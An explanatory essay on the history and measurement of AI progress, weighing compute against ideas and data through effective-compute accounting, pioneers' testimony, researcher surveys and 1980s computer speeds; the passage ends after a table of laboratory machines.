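# Compute, conceptual insight and the forecasting of AI progress since the 1980s

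## What "compute" and "ideas" mean, and what it is for one of them to drive progress

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that computers had been fast enough for intelligence thirty years earlier, but nobody had known how to program them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist and former student of McCarthy's, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines.

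Researchers have argued about the roles of compute and ideas in AI progress since at least the 1970s. Much of the disagreement is over facts about computers and programs, but some of it arises because people use the terms loosely. "Compute", "ideas" and "drove progress" can each mean several things, so two people can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Writers of the 1980s and 1990s usually gave a computer's speed instead, in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Total compute is speed multiplied by running time, so a slow computer that runs for a year can supply as much as a fast one that runs for an afternoon. People also use "compute"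 to mean the chips themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. Memory, data and money are separate inputs.

Even with the unit settled, it matters whose compute is meant. In an exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress followed the median researcher's computer or the largest one available to any AI researcher. If it followed the median, he pointed out, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

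### Hand-written rules and trained networks

Much early AI was symbolic. Programmers wrote down facts and rules in a formal language, and the program drew conclusions from them. McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed medical experts and turned what they heard into rules. According to McCarthy, MYCIN did better than medical students or practising doctors, within its limits. But it could use only the concepts its makers had given it, which included bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, hospitals or deaths.

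A neural network starts with almost no content of this kind. It consists of many simple calculating units, loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. To train the network, a computer runs an example through it, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a leading modern system, the computer repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. In a network trained on pictures, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to whole faces, though nobody wrote a rule for either.

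Each of those adjustments requires arithmetic, so training a larger network or training on more examples takes more compute. Symbolic programs can also use a lot of it, for instance when they search through chess moves, but their knowledge comes from people writing it down.

### Refinements, insights and data

"Ideas" is a vaguer word than "compute" and can refer to algorithmic progress or to conceptual insight. Algorithmic progress is any change of method that gives the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. A conceptual insight is narrower. It is a new idea about how to build an intelligent system, such as a new kind of method or a new way of representing knowledge.

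The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a schedule determines how that rate changes during training. A better schedule would count as algorithmic progress, but it adjusts a system that people already know how to build. The gain may also be tiny. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared common schedules on a small network and found negligible differences in the compute needed, though they add that schedules can make training more stable. The idea of having a program learn from examples is a different sort of achievement because it changes what the builder has to know. For example, someone can train a network to read handwriting without a theory of what makes a letter a "g".

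New ideas and small refinements both count as algorithmic progress, so measuring algorithmic progress does not measure insight. A hundredfold gain in efficiency could come from one new idea or from about 48 successive refinements of 10 per cent each. An insight can also produce no measured gain in efficiency. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by Erdil and colleagues, relies on efficiency measures, and its documentation acknowledges that these do not distinguish achieving an old capability with less compute from reaching a new one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post about large language models (LLMs, the text-trained networks behind chatbots), lists training on human feedback and image handling among the changes that efficiency figures do not really capture.

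Data is a third candidate, and it fits badly under either heading. A network that learns from examples needs examples, and more of them take more compute to process. Better examples, on the other hand, can bring a network to the same score with less compute, and from the outside that looks just like a better algorithm. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), argues that most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress in language models may be improvement in data, which would make the usual name a misnomer. One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. (That 3 per cent leaves out the compute spent on BERT itself, without which there would have been nothing to copy.)

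Researchers have not settled how much of the total is due to data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. They ran no data experiments of their own, and they measured how well a network predicts text rather than how well it performs tasks.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Compute drove progress" can mean at least three things, and so can "ideas drove progress".

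1. An accounting claim: of the growth in some measure between two dates, X contributed the larger share.
2. A counterfactual claim: without the growth in X, progress would have been much slower.
3. A bottleneck claim: at a given date X was the binding constraint, so that more of X would have helped a good deal and more of the other input would have helped little.

Bengio and colleagues make an accounting claim when they write that the past decade's advances came "largely" from larger training runs. Ho makes the same kind of claim in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, concluding that efficiency gains mattered less than the scaling of compute over the previous decade. McCarthy was describing a bottleneck, because he thought the machines were adequate but the understanding was missing.

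The accounting claim and the bottleneck claim can lead to opposite conclusions about the same years. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years, until around 1990, though they became far cheaper. An accounting of growth over that period would give the speed of those machines a share of zero, because it did not increase. But Moravec complained that AI was stuck because the machines had not become faster.

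The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised the general difficulty in the case of genes and environments. *Diversity and its causes* recounts his objection that how variation splits between the two causes depends on which genes and environments are in the sample. The split therefore cannot show how much either cause matters in general.

Counterfactual claims are difficult because they require saying what researchers would have done instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they expected to have them. Had compute stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that made better use of small runs, as academic laboratories to some extent do today. On that view, a freeze in compute would have slowed progress less than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues give a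 reason to think it would have slowed progress more. A method that works well only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers without much compute might never have noticed it.

### Effective compute and its shares

Most attempts to put numbers on the accounting claim use effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is the compute that a developer actually uses, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to some older method. If the new method needs one FLOP where the old one needed ten, A is 10. This factor is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) expresses the idea by comparing the number of operations needed to train the models of 2018 with the number needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they could do the same things.

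Suppose that over some period compute (C) grows 1,000-fold and efficiency (A) grows 10-fold. Effective compute (E), the product of the two, then grows 10,000-fold, or by four powers of ten. Three of those powers came from compute and one from efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale their shares are 3/4 and 1/4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum (log E = log A + log C), which can be divided into shares.

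Nobody observes A directly in the historical record. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the usual procedure is to take the improvement in capabilities, subtract what the growth in compute would explain, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Economists estimate productivity in the same way. This estimate of algorithmic progress also includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as better data, unless the analyst finds a way to remove them.

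An effect can sometimes be divided between two causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and notes that the question makes sense in classical physics. Each force has its own law, and the two forces add. The logarithms of A and C also add, but they are separate contributions only if A is the same however much compute the developer has. If a new method has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute on a small machine and a thousandfold increase on a large one, there is no single value of A to put into the formula.

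An invented example shows what goes wrong. Say that researchers test an old and a new method on an old and a new machine, and get these scores:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 12 | 80 |

The field went from 10 to 80, a gain of 70 points. The new machine alone would have added 10 points and the new method alone 2. The other 58 required both. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that each adds more when there is more of the other.

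Whether compute or ideas get credit for the 58 depends on which came first. If the machine arrived first, a historian would see the score rise by 10 when it was installed and by 60 when somebody found the new method, and would conclude that ideas drove most of the progress. If the method came first, the steps would be 2 and 68, and the historian would credit compute instead. The start and finish are identical in the two histories. Splitting the 58 evenly gives compute 39 points and the method 31, but that is a bookkeeping rule, and the four scores give no reason to choose it. Logarithms don't help either. The machine doubles the old method's score and the method multiplies the old machine's score by 1.2, so if the two effects simply multiplied, the final score would be 24 instead of 80.

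The counterfactual claim is true of both inputs here, since the score would be 20 or below if either were missing. The bottleneck depends on the date, because it is whichever input the field still lacks, the new machine (compute) or the new method (ideas). McCarthy and Moravec could both have been right, about different years or different problems.

Real methods sometimes behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of two designs on text. The LSTM, the older design, reads a passage in sequence and carries a running memory, while the transformer, introduced in 2017, weighs all parts of the passage against one another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with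 compute. Their largest networks had under 30 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is stronger evidence that such methods exist than of how far the gap widens. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same gain at every size, and E = A × C is a fair description of those.

Where it isn't, the formula can count gains from compute as gains from ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only makes the transformers bigger until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with size over those years, an analyst who measures against the LSTM will report tenfold algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm didn't change after the switch.

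Cunningham and colleagues also write down an extreme case. With C again for training compute, it is

capability = min(A, C) × C

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. Set C at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better methods. If compute then also rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000. They offer this as a limiting case and do not claim that AI works this way, but it shows how a field could hold good ideas for years with little to show for them.

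Something like that may have happened when computers learned to read print. Moravec reports that at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached about 10 MIPS, good programs recognised letters with hand-built detectors for parts of their shapes. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything that way. The idea of machines that learn from experience was older, and McCarthy dates proposals for a machine that would learn as a child does to the 1940s. Moravec took the episode as evidence that compute matters, and it is, but the programs could not have learned anything on faster computers unless someone had also worked out how to train them.

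Compute is easier to forecast than ideas because its prices and budgets leave records that one can plot and extend. In the 1980s Moravec estimated how much computing would match a brain, plotted the falling cost of computers, and read off the date at which a $10,000 machine would supply it, about 2020 or 2030. Small refinements can also be extrapolated, roughly, if enough of them arrive for their average pace to hold steady, but a single missing insight has no trend to extend. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary for human-level AI, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would come. If compute and ideas are complements, a forecast like Moravec's gives the date at which machines would be good enough for the right method, but not whether anyone will have found that method by then.

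## What AI pioneers said had held the field back

### Missing ideas

McCarthy based his claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough on a general principle. He argued that if people do a task better than computers, or if computers need a great deal of calculation to do it as well as people do, then programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

His main example was chess. In 2007, machines costing a few hundred dollars could play at master level, but mostly by examining hundreds of thousands of positions. He said that beating a world champion this way required examining 200 million positions per second. Chess programs made up for the methods they lacked with thousands of times as much computation, he wrote, and IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with many millions of times as much. He regretted that programmers had turned a good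 scientific subject into a sport, and compared them to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying them.

McCarthy's argument assumes that human chess players do little calculation. That is true if one counts only the positions a player consciously considers. Moravec counted the brain's processing, and by his estimates the brain is far faster than any computer AI researchers could use in the 1970s. If he is right, a program can use a lot of computation without being less efficient than a person, and McCarthy's conclusion doesn't follow.

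McCarthy's second example was Go. Go programs were still very bad in 2007, and he thought this was because they treated the board as a whole, whereas a human player mentally divides the position into smaller ones, analyses each, and then works out how they affect one another. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol with a combination of search and neural networks, though nobody had programmed that division into it. McCarthy, who died in 2011, could have argued that AlphaGo's heavy use of computation proved his point, but by that reasoning no success achieved with a lot of computation could ever count against him. A program with human ability that ran on a 1970s machine would have settled the matter in his favour, but he had no such program.

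Marvin Minsky, who started MIT's AI project with McCarthy, also thought the field was short of ideas. Around the time of his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Discover magazine asked him whether AI had gone bust in the 1980s. He replied that it had run out of high-level thinkers. He estimated that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and another 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction, and said they were making little progress because the methods were too simple. He thought a neural network could not reason logically because a system that calculates probabilities does not understand what the numbers mean.

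Minsky thought that what these systems lacked most was common sense. Early AI programs had proved theorems and done well in a calculus course, yet no machine could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reader. A computer that has learned that people dislike getting wet in the rain has trouble with the fact that they take showers. Minsky supposed that a person knows perhaps 50 million small pieces of commonsense knowledge and has some unknown way of finding the five or ten relevant to a new problem. He knew of only three or four researchers studying this.

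Unlike McCarthy, he believed he already had a design, and he thought he could build the machine in his book in three to five years with five good programmers. He did not ask for a faster computer. He complained that government agencies wanted to know what a researcher would do in each month of a contract, whereas the National Science Foundation had once been free to fund people rather than proposals.

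McCarthy had made a similar estimate himself half a century earlier. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled organising the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, in the belief that enough smart people could make substantial progress in a summer. He called this "very much over optimistic". Such estimates are hard to make because a researcher who thinks he has found the missing idea cannot tell how many others are missing.

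The same interview shows that McCarthy did care about access to computers. In 1957 he proposed time-sharing, which lets several people use one machine at once. Computers were expensive, and he wanted AI researchers to be able to sit at a terminal, watch what their programs did and improve them. A shortage of machine time can delay ideas as well as programs, since researchers find out which ideas are bad by testing them in programs.

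Minsky was still explaining why the field had stagnated in 2011, on a panel at MIT with other veterans. A year later a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the approach he had called too simple soon became the main one in AI.

### Missing knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading builder of expert systems such as MYCIN, thought that programs lacked facts. At a meeting of expert-system builders, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), he said that a program needs very little reasoning machinery: modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B"), a way of chaining such steps forwards from the facts or backwards from a question, and perhaps a few extras. Otherwise, he said, "it's knowledge all the way down". He pointed to the general problem solver that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert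 Simon had built around 1960, which used the same method on every kind of problem, and asked whether it had led anywhere. He was implying that it had not, which is less convincing now than in 2018 because a single language model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions.

Douglas Lenat acted on this view more thoroughly than anyone. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as explicit facts. Minsky told Discover that it held a couple of million facts, such as that people live in houses. That was about 4 per cent of the 50 million he thought a person had. McCarthy called the collection "large but spotty" and reported that only a few people hoped to reach human-level AI by assembling such knowledge bases. Speed mattered even to Cyc. At the 2018 meeting, the historian Hansen Hsu recalled Lenat saying that morning that his company had thrown out its general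 problem solver because it was too slow, and now chose among specialised techniques.

Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network researcher, thinks such projects face a worse obstacle than their size. Nobody has ever formalised most of what people know about the world, he argues in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016). People recognise a face or understand speech without being able to state the rules they use, so an interviewer cannot learn the rules from them.

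Feigenbaum's account had changed somewhat by 2018. The moderator asked him whether a program in the 1970s or 1980s could have learned an expert's rules from records of past cases, if the learning methods of 2018 had existed then. He said he didn't know, because nobody had a proper theory of why networks with many layers work. Reid Smith, another expert-system builder, then asked whether he had ever seen enough labelled examples (cases with the right answer attached) at that time. He had not. His group's program for diagnosing lung disease used 400 rules and about 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation. According to the Computer History Museum transcript, he compared a doctor's packaged expertise to a gold bar and labelled examples to gold dust. He said a learning program needs 100,000 grains of the dust and a tremendous amount of computer power.

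The comparison suggests that the shortages of knowledge and data were partly the same problem. A rule from an experienced doctor can sum up hundreds of cases, so a program that has the rule needs little calculation, but someone has to interview the doctor to get it. A program that learns directly from the cases avoids the interviews but needs far more examples and computing power. Interviewing doctors was a reasonable choice given the computers of the time and the lack of an internet from which to collect examples. To explain what changed, Smith first cites computing power, which he said rose by four orders of magnitude before specialised chips raised it much further. He then adds storage, the internet and free software libraries.

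Feigenbaum conceded that the computational linguists in AI had failed to solve machine translation, and that the solution came from collections of documents that already existed in two languages, such as Canada's in English and French. A program needed about a million examples. Herb Schorr, formerly of IBM, reminded the meeting that IBM had done "the French-Canadian thing" in the late 1980s, before Google, though getting it to work at scale took longer.

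This testimony is fairly strong because it goes against the pioneers' own interest. They had spent their careers writing rules, and they were explaining why a method that mostly does without rules had worked better. Feigenbaum still maintained that writing a novel or constructing a scientific theory was a matter of symbolic thinking, and several of his colleagues expected future systems to combine the two approaches.

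### Hinton's list

Geoffrey Hinton has given the best-known explanation in terms of computers and data. In 1986 he and two colleagues published a convincing demonstration of backpropagation, which works backwards through a neural network's layers to find how a change in each weight would alter the error. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on the method. Hinton told a lecture audience in 2015 that they had all drawn the wrong conclusions about why it failed. His slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list four real reasons:

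1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the initial weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity.

A non-linearity is the rule a unit uses to turn its weighted sum into an output. Without one, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

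The first two items are shortages of data and compute. The other two, the choice of initial weights and the choice of non-linearity, are mistakes of method. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weights and by the slope of the non-linearity. A common choice was the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. In a simple chain of seven units with weights of 1, at most (1/4)^7 of the signal reaches the start, or about one part in 16,000. Initial weights of 0.1 would cut it by a further factor of ten at every layer. The early layers then hardly learn. Hinton recommends the rectified linear unit instead, whose output is max(0, x), where x is the sum of the unit's inputs. Its slope is 1 for any positive x, so it doesn't shrink the signal.

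A computer of 1986 could have calculated max(0, x) more easily than the logistic curve, so nobody had to wait for better hardware to use it, although researchers with small networks had less reason to look for it. Both corrections are rather modest. They count as algorithmic progress because they make an existing design work, but calling them conceptual insights would be a stretch. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton describes the recipe as a lot of data, a lot of compute power and "a few technical tricks".

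The list does not show how much each item contributed to the failure, and the items are not independent. A network that learns very slowly because of its initial weights will make any computer look too slow. But if the computers really were millions of times too slow, better initial weights would not have made the networks of 1986 succeed.

Hinton's numbers are also imprecise. In his 2012 online course he gave the same explanation with smaller factors. According to the transcript of one lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, computers had been thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. In 2015 he described the same 1986 computers as millions of times too slow. He may have been comparing them with what bigger and more impressive networks needed, or he may have been speaking loosely. Either way, "millions" is not reliable as a measurement.

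Before the 2012 contest, Hinton had diagnosed the trouble differently. In his earlier slides, *What is wrong with back-propagation?*, he complained that the method needs labelled data, learns very slowly in networks with several layers, and can get stuck in poor local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves even though much better settings exist. The remedy he described in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* was pre-training, in which the network first learns to model unlabelled data and backpropagation then adjusts it using a smaller set of labelled examples.

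Pre-training was a new method, and much of the credit for it was Hinton's. The network that won in 2012 did not use it. Hinton still taught pre-training in 2015, but he also wrote in his slides that it is not necessary for the optimisation to work and helps mainly when labels are scarce. Both diagnoses included the shortage of labels and the slowness of training, but the later one no longer included poor local optima or a need for pre-training. Hinton gave up part of his claim to credit in making the later list, which is a reason to trust it.

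### LeCun and Schmidhuber

In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun developed the convolutional network at Bell Laboratories. It was the main exception to the failure of networks with many layers. A convolutional network looks at a small patch of the picture, say 10 pixels by 10, and slides the same detector across the whole image. *Deep Learning Comes of Age* (Communications of the ACM, 2013) explains that this worked on weak machines because a detector for 100 pixels has far fewer connections than one for millions of pixels, so the computer has much less to calculate.

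LeCun told Communications of the ACM that training networks with many layers, starting from unlabelled data, works well given fast computers and a great deal of data, and that researchers had only recently obtained either. His career supports both the case for insight and the case for computing power, since he got useful results from a good idea on slow computers and the same idea did far more on fast ones.

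Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on networks with many layers since the early 1990s. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a response to an article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, he argues that his group had successful methods long before 2006, but that everybody then had to wait for faster computers to make them commercially viable. His early systems stacked networks so that the lower ones first learned, without labels, to simplify the input for the ones above. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he says his group's networks were the first of their kind to win official pattern-recognition contests, in 2009, and had won eight by 2012.

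If the methods were complete by the early 1990s and the victories came about two decades later, something other than methods must explain the delay. Schmidhuber has a stake in that conclusion, because the earlier the ideas were complete, the more credit he deserves and the more of the delay is due to hardware. His claim is also narrower than it sounds, since a method can work in a laboratory for years before it is commercially viable. The networks that won the contests also differed from the 1991 system in more than the speed of their hardware.

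### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), drew a general rule from several such histories. He claims that in 70 years of AI research the most effective methods have been general ones that can use ever more computation.

Sutton's argument starts from the exponential fall in the price of computation. He says most researchers nevertheless work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case about the only way to improve a program is to build in what people know about its subject. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But it makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computation, and it takes time away from work on more general methods. Progress therefore levels off. Meanwhile, over a period only slightly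 longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available, and a rival method overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. Sutton says two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He concludes that researchers should build in ways of discovering knowledge rather than what people have already discovered.

He supports this with four cases:

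- In chess, deep search with special hardware beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition of programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- In a 1970s speech-recognition competition that DARPA (the US military's research agency) sponsored, statistical methods did better than ones that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
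- In vision, early programs looked for edges or for simple solid shapes, and modern neural networks dispense with most of that.

Paul McJones told the Computer History Museum meeting a similar story from an acquaintance in speech recognition, who had said that the more people with a background in linguistics they fired, the better the system worked.

McCarthy and Sutton agree that chess programs won through massive search and did not play as people do. McCarthy thought this showed what researchers still had to learn, whereas Sutton concludes that they should stop trying to learn it. They disagree about the purpose of AI research as much as about what holds it back.

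Sutton's rule is mainly directed against one kind of idea, the kind that builds a person's understanding of a subject directly into the program. It is less about compute versus ideas than people often assume. Search, learning, self-play and the statistical models of speech are all ideas, and he grants that breakthroughs came when computation was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". The four cases do show that researchers repeatedly overvalued built-in knowledge, but Sutton picked them, and all four are success stories. To know how reliable the rule is, one would also need to look at projects that scaled up search or learning and failed, and he mentions none.

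Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, replied the following week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. Convolutional networks, which Sutton's side counted as a triumph, recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because a person designed them to. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. For most problems, somebody still had to devise the right network and training procedure. Somebody also had to assemble and label the examples, which Brooks considered "just as much building knowledge in".

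In his example of what learning had missed, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign led a network for self-driving cars to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of images.

The rest of Brooks's reply is about the resources that networks use. People can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, which he thought unsustainable. The growth of computing power on a single chip was slowing. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a brain uses 20, and chips designed to save power tied their owners to one kind of network. He thought comparisons of methods should count all the resources used, including human effort.

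Sutton and Brooks disagree less about convolution than they appear to. Sutton writes that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and treats that as very little, while Brooks treats it as the essence of the method. Both descriptions are fair, because it is a small amount of knowledge, but it came from a person, and the networks would have needed far more computation without it.

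Brooks's forecast about cost has been less accurate. Chip improvements may have slowed, but the largest training runs kept growing after 2019 because companies were willing to pay for them. Sutton's essay still has supporters. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* applies it to language models, arguing that their performance follows scale more reliably than clever design. This is a quantitative claim, which well-chosen examples cannot establish.

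### What surveys add

These pioneers are all famous, but surveys also reach researchers whom nobody interviews. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and 2023 and included a question about the causes of progress both times. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. The 2023 survey had more than 2,700, according to *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future*, an interview with Grace on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

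*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which respondents estimated how the rate of AI progress over the past decade would have changed if only half as much of an input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the decline in the cost of computation, effort put into making training datasets larger and more available, funding, and progress in AI algorithms. Respondents estimated that halving the fall in computing costs would have had the largest effect, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the smallest. The differences were modest, and respondents thought every input had mattered substantially. The survey team took this as evidence against the common story that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

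The team also reported that far more people than expected answered 0 per cent (no effect) or 100 per cent (no progress at all), which suggested that some had misunderstood the question.

Suppose that the price of a fixed amount of computation fell from $100 to $10 over the decade. Half as large a fall could mean a drop of $45 instead of $90, to $55. It could also mean half as many halvings of the price, which gives about $32. A hurried respondent might instead imagine getting half as much computation for the money, which gives a price of $20. A researcher with $1,000 could buy about 18, 32 or 50 units in these three cases, compared with 100 at $10. Half as much "progress in AI algorithms" is even harder to picture, because it has no agreed unit.

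The question is counterfactual and takes away one input at a time, so even respondents who understood it perfectly would not be dividing up the credit. If compute and algorithms are complements, losing half of either could prevent most of the progress, and the answers can add up to much more than 100 per cent. The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for both computers and the researchers who produce the algorithms. The ranking shows which loss people in the field thought would have reduced progress most, and compute came first by a small margin.

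*Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 expert survey, asked how unlimited computing resources would change the rate of progress in AI research. It reports that 51.2 per cent of participants expected the rate to at least double. The paper stresses how widely the experts agreed that more computing would help, but nearly half of the participants thought that even an infinite supply would not double the pace. They presumably expected something else, such as ideas, data or people, to run short almost at once.

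There is some reason to doubt that researchers can answer questions like these. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which had response rates of 21 and 17 per cent. The 2016 survey used two wordings of what was meant to be the same question, about when machines would outperform people at all work, and the median answers were 2061 and 2138. In 2022 respondents predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although the judges concluded that it had reached that level in 2019. If researchers misdate past advances outside their own specialty, they are unlikely to be good at estimating what would have happened in a different decade.

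### Who said it in advance

Hinton, Feigenbaum, Schmidhuber and Sutton all gave these explanations when they already knew that large neural networks worked, or were beginning to work. The reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper on the winning 2012 network, begins by saying that backpropagation disappointed its advocates in the 1980s, and continues, "Twenty years later, we know what went wrong". That may be true, but success makes a single explanation look obvious when several had seemed reasonable before.

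In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 researchers would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation work well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called the support vector machine, bet against him, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says both were wrong because the obstacle was practical, not theoretical. He says the computers and datasets were too small, a possibility neither side of the bet mentioned.

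Hinton deserves credit for committing himself to neural networks decades before they succeeded, but that is different from having said in advance what they lacked. In the slides and talks from before 2012, he complained of slow learning and scarce labels, but presented pre-training as the way around both. Moravec, who had never staked his career on backpropagation, made the clearest advance commitment to hardware. Jeff Dean of Google also made that commitment, through engineering rather than an essay. According to Hinton's 2015 slides, Dean decided that neural networks might do amazing things with enough computation, and built the infrastructure to train big ones on a lot of data.

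McCarthy and Minsky also spoke before 2012, without knowing how the field would develop. Minsky made the specific claim that neural networks were too simple to get much further, and he was wrong. McCarthy's claim is harder to judge. He expected that somebody would eventually build a machine that learned by reading and from experience, but he thought the learning programs of 2007 were too limited in what they could represent. The machines that have since learned a great deal by reading are neural networks, and they use vastly more computation than anybody had in the 1970s. This does not prove that every successful method must use so much computation, but McCarthy's claim still has no working example to support it, whereas many systems support the claim that more computation would help.

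The testimony is skewed toward methods that succeeded. People quote Hinton's list because his method eventually worked, but anyone whose method disappointed can blame slow computers. McCarthy's 2007 article describes genetic programming, in which a computer breeds random programs and keeps the fittest over millions of generations, and Minsky listed genetic algorithms among the methods that were not getting far. Supporters of these methods could say that they too need machines a million times faster, and some of them may be right. If dozens of other approaches were waiting for the same machines and gained nothing when they arrived, then progress depended both on more compute and on someone having picked the right method long before.

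Parts of Hinton's explanation can be tested, which is an advantage over most of the others. An experimenter can put the old non-linearity and initial weights back into a modern network, or train a 1980s design on a modern computer and dataset, and measure what happens.

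## The computers and research programmes of the 1980s

Moravec's explanation is easier to check than most, because there are records of how fast old computers were and what they cost. He estimated that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but that AI programs in 1990 still had only about 1 MIPS to run on. He thought people who judged AI by its first fifty years were therefore misled, because the field had little chance to progress for thirty of those years.

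### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, gains in computing gave AI researchers cheaper machines of about the same speed. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), defence money gave them the use of $10 million machines in the mid-1960s. They had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. *The big freeze* (Moravec, 1998), a chart of AI computers, attributes the lost improvements to shrinking funding spread over more machines. Habit also played a part, because McCarthy and others had taught their students that existing machines were fast enough.

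By 1990 a 1 MIPS computer cost $1,000 and nobody needed a cheaper one, so from then on researchers got faster machines instead. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, puts research robots at 1,000 MIPS by the end of the decade.

Moravec published a long table of historical computers with his 1998 essay. The table below takes four machines of the kind he names as typical of AI laboratories and pairs each with the fastest computer he lists from within a year of it.

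| Year | AI laboratory machine | Price | MIPS | Fastest machine listed | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | DEC PDP-1 | $150,000 | 0.12 | Atlas | 1.4 |
| 1968 | DEC PDP-10 | $500,000 | 0.66 | CDC 7600 | 26 |
| 1977 | DEC VAX-11/780 | $200,000 | 1.0 | Cray-1 | 150 |
| 1986 | Sun-3 | $10,000 | 2.1 | Cray-2 | 824 |

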